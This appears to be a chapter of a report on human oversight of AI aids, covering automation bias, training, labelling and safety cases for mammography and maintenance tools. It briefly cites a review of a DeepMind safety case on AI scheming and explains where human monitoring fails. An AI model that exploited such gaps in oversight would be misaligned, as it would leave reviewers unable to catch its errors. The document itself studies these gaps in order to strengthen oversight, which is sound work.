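Maintainers are starting to use AI themselves. EASA lists predictive maintenance, in which a model forecasts which parts will fail, among the uses that aviation is exploring. A maintainer who uses such a tool is also its operator, and may replace a sound part because the tool predicts that it will fail, or skip an inspection because the tool has raised no warning. The experiments on automation bias tested doctors, pilots and students, so the size of the effect among maintainers is uncertain.

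EASA proposes that the checks on a tool should depend on how far people rely on it. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should be qualified if maintainers use that output for safety-related work without such verification. The distinction is sensible, but applying it depends on how maintainers use the tool in practice. An engineer may check every forecast at first and stop after a year of correct ones, and the tool would then need a qualification that nobody had thought necessary.

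False alarms from predictive maintenance tools are also hard to detect, because once engineers replace a part, they don't find out whether it would have failed. An airline could test at least a sample of the parts it removes to learn how many were sound.

The Lion Air case suggests that a diagnostic aid would help only if it had the right information. KNKT found that engineers tended to search the fault-finding manual by the symptom pilots had reported instead of starting with the aircraft's maintenance messages, a habit that could lead them to the wrong repair. An AI aid that relied on the captain's log entry might well have pointed to the wrong repair too, but one that used the flight data could have compared the two sensors and found the 21-degree difference.

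### How fault reports get lost

Users often notice a fault before the maintainer does, but they may not recognise a fault in an AI system. A radiologist whose aid has a sensitivity of 90% expects it to miss one cancer in ten, so one more miss does not seem unusual enough to report. In the earlier example, the fall to 80% caused about seven extra misses in nearly 14 months, which is less than one each if spread among ten radiologists. Only someone who collects their reports could see a pattern.

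Support staff are the natural people to do this, but a help desk typically handles calls one at a time. If a radiologist calls to say that the aid is flagging too many images, the person who answers may confirm that the software is running and close the call. The call record would be more useful if it included the scanner, the software version and an example image, and if the maintainer could see similar calls together.

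Staff also need to agree on when separate reports amount to one problem. Lion Air treated a fault as repetitive if it occurred twice in 30 days, while the company that maintained its aircraft required three occurrences. The flight recorder showed the speed and altitude warnings on three flights before the sensor was replaced, but crews had logged them only twice, too few to count as a repetitive fault under the maintenance company's definition.

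Hospitals can't rely on users' reports alone to find an AI system's errors. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that people seldom report adverse events with medical devices. It suggests that where AI reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, radiologists should read a random sample of them. Otherwise, the hospital would lose its usual way of finding errors, comparing one reader's report with another's.

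But random checks of this kind find very few errors. If 1% of patients have a condition and the AI's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, a radiologist who rereads 1,000 X-rays that it passed as normal will find about two missed cases instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital would learn more by also rereading X-rays of patients who later turned out to be ill, since the missed diagnoses are among those.

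## Training the users and training the system

A maintainer who learns how an AI system fails has to pass that knowledge on to its users, usually through an instructor. The cases she has collected may also go to labellers, who prepare the data for the next version. Poor work by instructors or labellers leaves operators with more errors to catch.

### What users need to know

A radiologist can probably learn to read a detection aid's marks in an afternoon. To supervise the aid, she needs to know more:

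- Where it fails: an overall accuracy figure is little help if she doesn't know which tumours, patients and scanners give it trouble.
- How to check it: for example, she might search the whole image before she looks at the marks.
- When to stop it: if the aid starts flagging nearly every image from one scanner, she should know whether she may switch it off and whom to call.
- How to work without it, on a normal day's list of patients.

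An instructor can test all of this by mixing wrong outputs with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones the trainee catches, staging a fault to see whether she stops the aid, and then giving her a set of images to read without it. The results are better evidence than an attendance record because, as Gan and Gan point out, course hours don't show that anyone has learned anything.

The aid's weaknesses are the hardest part to teach, because even the developer may not know them all. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) warns that a usually reliable system may confidently predict a low risk of cancer for an unfamiliar kind of case instead of failing safely. Trainees therefore have to learn to recognise unusual images, such as those from a new scanner, and to doubt the aid's results for them even when those results look ordinary.

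### Letting trainees see the system fail

People who have only been told that a system can fail may still not watch it closely. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures. The researchers recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when a fault occurred, diagnosed it and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by looking up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

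The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. In a second session they trained with the aid, and the researchers told them all that it could fail and that they should check it. During this training, the aid missed two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

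Students who had seen the aid miss faults in training looked up about 19 readings a minute while no alarm was sounding, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. Only 18% of them failed to catch the first missed fault in time, compared with 80% of the other group. By the second miss the difference had almost gone (18% and 22%), presumably because the other group had learned the same lesson from the first one. In training, people can learn it without anyone getting hurt.

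But the training had only a narrow effect. Both groups looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and 74% of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, with no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, trainees saw wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. They later checked diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system any more closely when the aid was silent. Instructors therefore need to show trainees both kinds of error. By analogy, a radiologist who practises only on false marks may get better at dismissing them but no better at finding the cancers an aid has left unmarked.

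Three or four of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis (about 20%) had looked up every reading that contradicted it. They needed to learn what the readings meant, so telling them to check more would not have helped.

Each group had about a dozen students, who encountered the test failures soon after their training. The study therefore doesn't show how long the effect would last in a hospital where the aid seldom makes an obvious mistake. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether they had seen it fail before, in *Misuse of automation*. Failures had stronger effects than good experiences, which is encouraging because instructors can show trainees only a few failures.

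Instruction alone has a poor record. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", even in experts. More recently, the doctors in Pakistan who took a 20-hour AI course still followed ChatGPT's errors. However, preventing the bias completely is a high standard. *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper about AI in recruitment, cites a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias and been encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. A lecture is therefore worth giving, but Skitka and colleagues' experiment with crews suggests that a hospital shouldn't count on it to make radiologists find what the aid has missed.

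### A curriculum for endoscopists

In December 2025 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy published *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, for doctors who use AI. Their field had no training standard for AI at the time. The curriculum has three phases.

Before adopting AI, endoscopists should be competent in standard procedures and understand the basics of AI. Suggested topics include how models learn, how data quality affects them, what performance figures mean and where a system is unreliable. Endoscopists should also practise on approved systems, since experience with a particular tool may matter more than theory.

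During training, trainees learn not to rely exclusively on AI for clinical decisions, and they study the biases that affect how people use it. These include automation bias and algorithm aversion, in which a person who has seen the AI make a mistake ignores its later advice even when it is right. Showing trainees the AI's failures could cause this aversion, so an instructor could also show them cases that people miss and the AI finds. Mori and colleagues similarly recommend giving endoscopists realistic expectations of each system.

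In the last phase, hospitals monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after they introduce the AI. They may withdraw it if results get worse, and may need to pause its use to see how well the endoscopists perform without it.

The curriculum rests on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies for its taskforce to grade the evidence in the usual way. The taskforce voted on six statements, each needing 80% agreement to pass. All six passed in the first round, with 90% to 99% agreement. The statement with the most support was that educational programmes should be developed, but it doesn't specify their content. None of the six sets a required number of hours or cases, or a test that endoscopists must pass.

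Mori and colleagues found no study, in endoscopy or elsewhere, of training in how to interact with AI, although Bahner and colleagues' experiment with an older kind of automation comes close. They also list five ways to reduce automation bias: training, fewer false alarms, a lighter mental load, more transparent decisions and easier interfaces. Instructors can provide only the training.

The curriculum also gives no advice on whether beginners should use AI from the start or learn the basic skills first, because the evidence is too limited.

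### Learning with AI help

When to introduce AI depends partly on whether people can learn a skill while AI does some of the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this with 52 software developers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic's summary describes the developers as mostly junior, though more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

The developers had to learn Trio, a library for the programming language Python that lets a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with it as fast as they could. Half of them had a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could write complete solutions. The other half could use documentation and web search, according to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why Anthropic study finds*. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without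 AI on concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale. Shen and Tamkin call this a 17% difference, though it is about 15% of the available marks. The gap is substantial, at nearly three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The groups differed most on finding errors, the skill a person needs to catch an AI's mistakes. Developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own.

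The AI group gained little speed in return. They averaged about 23 minutes, compared with 25 for the group without AI, and the difference was not statistically significant. Everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
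|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

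The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, which averaged about 65%. The 12 in the first three rows averaged about 33%. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been more able or more interested to begin with. The groups are also tiny. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to different ways of using AI.

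Other trials reviewed in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) conflict on whether using AI raises or lowers people's average performance once they no longer have it. In one by Contractor and Reyes, 211 people took supervised tests, and those who had been given an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher without it. Most of the gain remained a week later. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, people who had used AI later did worse without it (d of about −0.42).

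The trial results are more consistent on who benefits. Contractor and Reyes found that the gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when it was taken away. In the larger set, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because people chose what to ask for. Still, an instructor loses little by telling trainees to attempt a problem first and then ask for an explanation.

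A polyp detector gives answers without explanations that a trainee could learn from. Pedersen and colleagues expected the gains from AI to last after it was removed, but the inexperienced endoscopists in their study showed no significant lasting gain.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also show that participants in a test of unaided skill may use AI anyway. About 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it in the first pilot, and about 25% did in the second, despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings.

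### Why instructors struggle to keep up

An update to an AI system can change the mistakes it makes, so last year's course may teach trainees to look for the wrong ones. Existing rules for keeping instructors current are designed for subjects that change slowly. For example, the Military Aviation Authority's *Human Factors training requirement* (2026), which applies to UK defence aviation, makes newly qualified human factors facilitators give their first session alongside an experienced colleague. They must then lead at least one session every six months and revalidate after five years. Their trainees need a refresher at least every two years.

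These intervals are sensible for subjects such as fatigue and communication. But a developer could release several versions of an AI system in two years, so AI courses also need a review whenever the system changes. The maintainer can pass on the cases that only the old version got right, so that trainees can see where their habits are out of date.

Simulators have a similar weakness. A flight simulator can reproduce an engine failure because engineers know how an aircraft behaves when an engine stops. Nobody has a complete list of a learned system's errors, and an instructor who invents some will probably choose obvious ones. Trainees might catch every planted error and still miss the system's real ones. Recordings of mistakes the system has made in the trainees' own hospital are more realistic, but an update may make them obsolete. Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation with deliberate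 practice has outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. They add that someone has to check for each task whether the exercises cover the range of cases in routine work.

Good instructors are also scarce. *Expert-AI Collaborative Training for Novice Endoscopists* (2025) describes the expert who should direct each training programme. This person monitors trainees' skills, keeps records of their procedures, assesses them against set standards and updates the curriculum. In practice, too few experts have the time to supervise beginners.

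Some future instructors may never have had the unaided skill they are supposed to teach, which is Bainbridge's worry about the second generation of operators. A doctor who learned colonoscopy with AI marking the polyps can't easily demonstrate a thorough search without it or tell whether a trainee's search is thorough, and she may not know this about herself. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (2024) raises the possibility that AI help holds back people's skills without their noticing. Shen and Tamkin's results are slightly reassuring, because developers who used AI reported learning less than those who didn't. Rather than rely on instructors to notice, a hospital can give them the same unaided test as their trainees and record how its best endoscopists search while they are still working.

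### How labels go wrong

A large dataset can partly average out labellers' random mistakes, but systematic mistakes are worse. If labellers regularly overlook faint tumours, the model learns to treat faint tumours as normal. The developer may not find out, because the same sort of people usually label the test images. If a model correctly marked a faint tumour, the test would then count it as a false alarm.

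Fatigue causes some mistakes, though its effect on image reading seems to vary. *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy* (Krupinski and colleagues, 2010) tested how well 40 radiologists found fractures before and after a day's work. Their accuracy, measured as the area under the curve, fell slightly from 0.885 to 0.852. A trial in English breast screening (Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, 2016) suggests that tiredness within a session may matter less. The two readers of each batch worked through it in opposite orders, so any lapse late in the batch would affect different women. This made no difference to the number of cancers found among about 1.2 million women. Neither result transfers directly to labelling, which is more monotonous than clinical work and has no patient waiting for the answer.

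Experts also disagree when they are rested. In a 2015 study by Elmore and colleagues, 115 US pathologists diagnosed breast biopsies from microscope slides. They matched the consensus of an expert panel in 75% of readings overall but only 48% of readings for atypia, a condition between harmless and cancerous. A dataset with one pathologist's label for each slide would hide most of this disagreement.

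When several people label the same image, the majority can outvote one person's mistake. If three people each mislabel 10% of images independently, the majority is wrong for 2.8%. Voting is less useful when the image is ambiguous, because a two-to-one vote gives the same label as a unanimous one, so the disagreement is lost unless the developer keeps the individual votes.

Vague instructions make even equally skilled labellers disagree. If they are told to "mark anything suspicious", one will outline every faint shadow and another only obvious tumours. Longer instructions may not solve this. Rädsch and colleagues gave 156 professional annotators and 708 online workers instructions with different amounts of detail (*Labelling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, 2023). Adding example pictures greatly improved their work, but adding only more text did not.

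To save time, many developers have a model suggest labels for people to correct. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* (2023) warns that automation bias may enter the data this way. The warning has support from the experiments in which annotators left wrong suggestions uncorrected and radiologists followed wrong categories. The radiologists were interpreting images, but labellers also choose categories for images.

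### Measuring agreement with kappa

Developers often judge the quality of labels by how often labellers agree, but the raw percentage can be misleading when a condition is rare. Suppose two labellers each go through the same 1,000 images, and each marks 10 as showing the condition, but not the same 10. If no image is marked by both, they still agree on 980 of the 1,000 images, or 98%.

| | B marks cancer | B marks no cancer | Total |
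|---|---|---|---|
| A marks cancer | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A marks no cancer | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The labellers agree on 900 of the 1,000 images, or 90%, but most of that agreement is about images that nearly anyone would call normal. They agree on only 50 of the 150 images in which at least one labeller saw cancer.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

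Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each labeller had marked 90% of images "no cancer" at random, both would have chosen "no cancer" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and "cancer" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

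The same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.8 if each labeller had marked half of the images positive. A developer therefore shouldn't compare kappas between a dataset where the condition is common and one where it is rare. Looking at the images the labellers disagreed about is more informative and may reveal a gap in the instructions.

Kappa also can't show whether the labels are right. Two labellers who accept every suggestion from the same model will have a kappa of 1, and both will have copied all its mistakes. To measure accuracy, the developer needs some images with answers from a better source, such as biopsies, and can slip them into the labellers' normal work.

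### When users' decisions become training data

Operators of an AI system produce labels as a by-product of their work. Each time a radiologist accepts or overrules a mark the software has made on a scan, the software can store her decision, and the developer can use it to retrain the model. These labels are cheap and come from real patients' scans. But if automation bias leads her to accept a wrong mark, retraining on her decision can reinforce the model's error.

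Suppose an AI aid marks the cancer in 90 of 100 women with cancer and misses it in ten, and the radiologists accept all 90 correct marks. In Taib and colleagues' experiment, readers using AI caught 39% of the cancers it missed, while readers working without AI caught 71%. At those rates, the radiologists would record about six of the ten missed cancers as normal with the aid, compared with about three without it.

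Those six wrong labels are especially harmful because they cover the kind of cancer the aid already misses. In retraining, they count as evidence that the aid was right to leave those cancers unmarked. They also inflate the aid's measured sensitivity. Judged by the radiologists' decisions, it found 90 of 94 cancers, or 96%, but its true sensitivity is 90%. If that figure leads radiologists to trust the aid more, they will overrule it less often, and the next round of data will contain even fewer corrections.

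Overrides can also teach the model errors. A radiologist who dismisses a correct mark teaches it to leave similar tumours unmarked. When a system predicts future events, even a correct response to its warning can produce a wrong label. If a nurse acts on a sepsis alert and early treatment prevents the illness, the record may show a false alarm, and a model retrained on that record may learn not to warn about the next such patient.

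Better records help a little. A radiologist may accept an output after checking it carefully or without looking, and the software should record which happened if it can tell. But even a careful check isn't independent when the AI has influenced it. The students who looked up every reading still followed the wrong diagnosis.

To break the loop, the developer needs labels that don't depend on the AI's output. They can come from biopsies, from cancers that appear later, or from radiologists who read the images without seeing the AI's marks. These radiologists should read some images that the AI passed as normal, because its missed cancers are among them. The developer should also keep some independently labelled cases out of training, to test each new version against labels that earlier versions didn't influence.

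Breast screening programmes with two readers can get independent labels with little extra work if only one reader sees the AI's marks. A programme that replaces its second reader with AI loses this source, so it would have to use some of the reading time it saves to have readers label images without the AI.

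## How an assurance case should treat the people

Before a hospital starts using the mammography aid, it has to show that patients will be safe. The aid will miss some cancers, so the hospital will probably say that its radiologists will catch them. Reviewers have to ask whether radiologists who are busy, used to the aid and perhaps out of practice would catch them.

### How a safety case works

Engineers set out this kind of argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It is one type of assurance case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, defines an assurance case as an "auditable artifact that provides a convincing and sound argument for a claim". The hospital's safety case might have these parts:

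- Claim: screening with the aid misses no more cancers than screening without it.
- Context: one version of the aid, two models of scanner, women aged 50 to 70, and a radiologist who reads every image.
- Argument: the aid catches most cancers, and radiologists catch enough of the rest.
- Evidence: the aid's results on local images, and radiologists' results on the cancers it missed.

Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the argument or the evidence. For example, the radiologists who produced the evidence might have had twice as long for each image as they would in the clinic. The hospital would then have to collect better evidence or make a narrower claim. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a way to describe and manage defeaters.

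The context should describe the people as carefully as the software. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the main claim identify the model version, the tasks, the operating conditions and who has authority over the system. It also recommends stating which changes would require the organisation to restrict the system or validate it again. Those changes should include a cut in reading time, which could make screening less safe even if the software stays the same.

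### If the AI errs, a person will prevent the harm

Many safety arguments depend on the claim that people will catch an AI system's errors. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) interviewed practitioners, who almost all agreed that a "human in the loop" is the current default. Many expected people to move "on the loop", where they would supervise the system without controlling it directly. One interviewee, discussing the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system grew. But evidence that people catch errors when they approve every step doesn't show that they will still catch them when they only supervise.

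The claim can also be too vague to test. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a Google DeepMind safety case for relying on human oversight without adequately specifying what that oversight would involve in practice. The reviewers also thought the case relied on a weak comparison between AI systems and human employees. AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, may all make the same mistake, and can produce more output than people could realistically review.

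To make the claim testable, a hospital can divide it into seven premises.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The person is attending | Records of what people check on ordinary shifts, including long, quiet ones | Approvals that take less time than reading the output would |
| She can see the error from evidence independent of the AI | For each type of error, a source of information that stays correct when the AI is wrong | A second display that uses the same sensor or model |
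| She judges it to be an error | Trials with wrong outputs like those the AI really produces | People who see the contrary evidence and still follow the AI |
| She has time | Times from the first sign of trouble to a completed action, including those of the slowest people | An alert that comes too late, or a queue of other problems |
| She has the skill | Recent unaided tests on cases with known answers | Test scores from before the AI arrived, with no test since |
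| She has the authority and means to act | Drills or real events in which people stopped the system in time | A stop control that works too slowly, or managers who punish stoppages |
| The system is still the one she was trained on | Version records, local tests after each change and retraining where needed | An update, a new scanner or drift since the last test |

One failed premise can be enough, as when the Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire but little independent evidence.

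The errors a person can see depend on the stage at which she checks the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a paper about AI agents, points out that someone who approves an agent's overall plan can't catch a wrong detail in a later step. The safety case should therefore state whether the person approves a plan, watches the work or inspects the result, and which errors she could see at that stage. The paper also lists what she needs in order to act, including the ability to reject or change a plan, pause the agent, withdraw its access to other systems and restore a safe state.

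A written procedure is weak evidence for any of these premises. A procedure that requires a radiologist to review every image shows what the hospital has told her to do, but not whether she does it well enough to find what the aid missed. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly recommends that oversight rules require a demonstrated ability to override a system, not just a reviewer's presence.

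### Seven premises at 95%

If each of the seven premises holds 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven hold together about 70% of the time (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). The person would then fail to prevent the harm from about three in every ten errors. For all seven to hold together 95% of the time, each would have to hold about 99.3% of the time.

The premises aren't independent, though. A busy shift reduces both a radiologist's time and her attention, and an aid that rarely errs can lead her to check less and lose practice. The more often failures coincide, the more often all seven premises hold. They would all hold 95% of the time if they always failed together, but only 65% of the time if no two ever did.

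This kind of dependence raises the overall chance that all the premises hold, but it can make the person much less useful if the premises tend to fail when the AI errs. Suppose that conditions are difficult a tenth of the time, and that each premise holds 59% of the time in those conditions and 99% of the time otherwise, for an average of 95%. If the premises are independent within each set of conditions, all seven hold together 93% of the time in ordinary conditions but only about 2% of the time in difficult ones. Overall, they all hold 84% of the time, well above 70%. But if half of the AI's errors happen in difficult conditions, the person prevents the harm from only 48% of all its errors.

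Difficult conditions often affect the machine and the person at the same time. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, Waymo's cars needed more help just as its remote assistants were falling behind. A safety case should therefore estimate how often each premise holds when the AI is wrong. That rate may be much lower than the average over all shifts. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence and common causes of failure.

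### Task analysis for every role

To find out where the premises might fail, analysts start with a task analysis. They break a job into steps and record what the person needs to know at each step, what she decides and does, how long she has and what happens if she gets it wrong. They should watch the work as well as read the procedure, because people often do a job differently from how the manual describes it.

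To find a cancer that the aid missed, a radiologist might first search the whole image before she turns on the aid's marks. She then compares the image with the woman's previous mammogram, decides whether a faint shadow matters and recalls the woman if it does. If the software shows the marks as soon as the image opens, she can't do the first step as planned. Analysing the task reveals this problem before any patient is at risk.

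The other roles need the same treatment. A maintainer decides whether the aid can return to service, an instructor chooses which errors trainees see, a labeller decides what counts as a tumour, and support staff decide which calls to pass on. A safety case that covers only the radiologist omits most of the people who determine whether the aid is still the one she was trained to use.

The phrase "human in the loop" can refer to several different tasks. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions: in aviation the person prevents unintended harm, with autonomous weapons they authorise serious actions, and in machine learning they provide feedback for training. An AI agent's user may have to do all three at once, so analysts should check whether each task leaves enough time for the others.

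A checklist can help analysts notice what they have left out. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* lists 165 requirements in eight areas, from human-centred design to organisational readiness, because most existing human factors assurance methods weren't designed for AI. Early use of the list on two cockpit prototypes and one air traffic control prototype suggests that design teams find it usable, but doesn't show that systems that meet the requirements are safer.

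### Hazard analysis of human-AI interaction

Once analysts know the tasks, they can look for ways in which the exchange between person and machine might go wrong. Larwood and colleagues base their method on paired decision loops, a type of diagram from earlier work by LaMonica and colleagues (2022). The person and the AI system each observe the situation, orient themselves, decide and act, perhaps at very different speeds. The method has five steps:

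1. Draw the activities of person and machine side by side, with their decision loops.
2. Mark every point at which information or a command passes between them.
3. Ask a standard set of questions about how each exchange could fail.
4. Turn the general answers into failures specific to the system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Some of the questions concern the machine's output. How often is it acceptable, and do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? Does the same input always give the same output? Does a small change in the input change the output a lot? How does the system handle and report uncertainty? Does its performance fall gradually or suddenly near the limits of the conditions it was built for? Another question is whether the person uses the output as the designer intended.

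Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that is green above 50% and red otherwise. If the value hovers around 50%, the light keeps changing and the operator can't act on it. A designer could require the value to rise to 55% before the light turns green and fall to 45% before it turns red. The tracing step matters because a later part of the system can reduce or worsen a failure like this.

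In one imaginary example, an air traffic controller can't understand a recommendation from a tool that sequences landings. This could be because the tool is working with data at the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or because small changes in its input keep altering the sequence. Training the controller to trust the tool more would address neither cause.

The analysis finds and classifies possible failures but doesn't estimate how often they happen. Larwood and colleagues intend it to supplement established human factors and safety methods. Its diagrams focus on exchanges between a person and a machine. Before the Lion Air crash, much of the vital information got lost between pilots and engineers, so analysts should also examine exchanges between people.

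### Human reliability estimates

Human reliability analysis puts numbers on these failures. Its basic quantity is the human error probability:

Human error probability = number of errors ÷ number of opportunities for error

Analysts often have no such counts for the task in question, so they adjust a figure from a similar one. In HEART, a method that the engineer Jeremy Williams developed in the 1980s, the analyst chooses a general type of task with a basic error probability. She then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes errors more likely:

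Factor = (maximum effect − 1) × share of that effect present + 1

For example, HEART gives a routine, highly practised task a basic error probability of 0.02. A shortage of time to notice and correct errors can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that 40% of this effect is present, the factor is (11 − 1) × 0.4 + 1 = 5, and the error probability is 0.10. An analyst who put the share at 80% would get 0.18, so the result depends heavily on judgement.

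The estimate also depends on choosing the right type of task. Reading mammograms is routine and highly practised, but the readers in Taib and colleagues' experiment missed 61% of the cancers that the AI had missed, so an estimate of 10% would have been far too optimistic for those cases. Nobody should expect a basic probability from older industrial work to show how often a doctor will spot a mistake in a chatbot's fluent answer.

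The methods are more useful for showing how much dependence matters. Swain and Guttmann's 1983 handbook for US nuclear regulators has formulas for the chance that a second person fails after the first has failed. If each of two people misses 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. With what the handbook calls high dependence, the second person's chance of failing becomes (1 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55, and 5.5% of errors get past both. A hospital that relies on a second reader in its assurance case therefore needs to show how independent that reader is of the first. Estimates like these can help the hospital decide which premises to test first, but it shouldn't use them instead of testing.

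### Trials with seeded errors

A trial that seeds errors among ordinary cases can test several premises together, including how they depend on one another. Gan and Gan recommend that the organisation first specify the type of error, how soon people have to catch it and what information they will have. The organisation then tests people, both with and without the AI, on cases that are new to them and have independently established answers.

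For the hospital's claim, the errors have to be cancers that the aid misses. If the aid catches 90 of 100 cancers and radiologists catch only 39% of the other ten, they and the aid together catch about 94%. That combined rate is high mostly because of the aid, so it is a poor measure of how well radiologists catch the cancers the aid misses.

The strength of the result depends on the number of seeded errors. A team that catches 90% of errors has about a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047), and a team with a lower detection rate has a smaller chance. Catching all 29 seeded errors therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The table gives the number of errors needed for other target rates at the same confidence.

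| Detection rate to support | Errors needed if the team misses none | If it misses one | If it misses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The hospital has to choose the number of test errors and the number of allowed misses before the trial starts. If a team that catches 90% of errors could take the 29-error test three times and report only its best result, its chance of passing would rise from 4.7% to 13%. Even a team that catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching all 29, so a hospital that expects a few misses should plan a longer trial.

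Realistic cases may be hard to find. If an aid misses 10% of cancers and six in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, a hospital would have to screen about 48,000 women to find about 290 cancers and collect 29 misses. It could borrow cases from other hospitals, but their scanners and patients may differ from its own.

The result also applies only to the people and types of error in the trial. If one radiologist reads all 29 images, the trial shows only how well she performs, and her colleagues may do worse. A trial that contains only faint masses gives no evidence about specks of calcium.

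The trial also needs enough sound cases, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases measures d′, their index of how well people distinguish the two, with a standard error of about 0.25. Raising the number of sound cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16. When false alarms are rare, most of the uncertainty in d′ comes from the sound cases.

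Scoring the AI alone on the same cases shows whether the people add anything. In Gan and Gan's model, reviewers who catch 50% of errors unaided, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, should catch 91% with a checker that catches 80% alone. If they catch only 80% with it, they are adding nothing, perhaps because they defer to the checker or because they miss the same errors it does. This comparison works best when the checker gives a graded score, since a pass or fail result discards some of its information.

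### From the trial to the field

People who pass a trial may still miss errors in ordinary work, because in a trial they know they are being tested and errors are usually much more common. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. When a radiologist rechecks images that an aid has passed as normal, fewer than 1% may show a cancer.

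A trial may overstate how well staff catch errors, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones and the staff who volunteer may be unusually good. A short trial also can't show whether people will check less after a year of correct outputs. But staff could do better in service than in the trial, since a real patient gives them more reason to be careful and researchers sometimes choose especially hard cases. A hospital can't tell which effect is larger without measuring performance in service.

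One way is to plant an occasional error in normal work. At one a week, a hospital would need nearly seven months to plant 29, and longer if it wanted separate results for each radiologist. It could pool results with other hospitals, but the average might then conceal poor results at one of them.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends evaluating oversight by detection, the quality of interventions, time, mental load and recovery. In service, a hospital could measure:

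- Detection: the share of planted and later-confirmed errors that people caught, with and without the AI.
- Interventions: how often people overruled the AI, and how often they were right. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns of acceptance.
- Time: how long people took to act, including the slowest responses.
- Mental load: cases per person and the number of staff on duty compared with the number in the safety case.
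- Recovery: whether the work returned to a safe state after someone stopped the system.

The safety case should link these measures to decisions. For example, if radiologists miss more planted cancers than the agreed limit, the hospital might bring back a second reader until it has found the cause. After an update to the aid, the hospital should treat the old trial as evidence about the old version and repeat at least the cases where the two versions differ.

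### Green's objection

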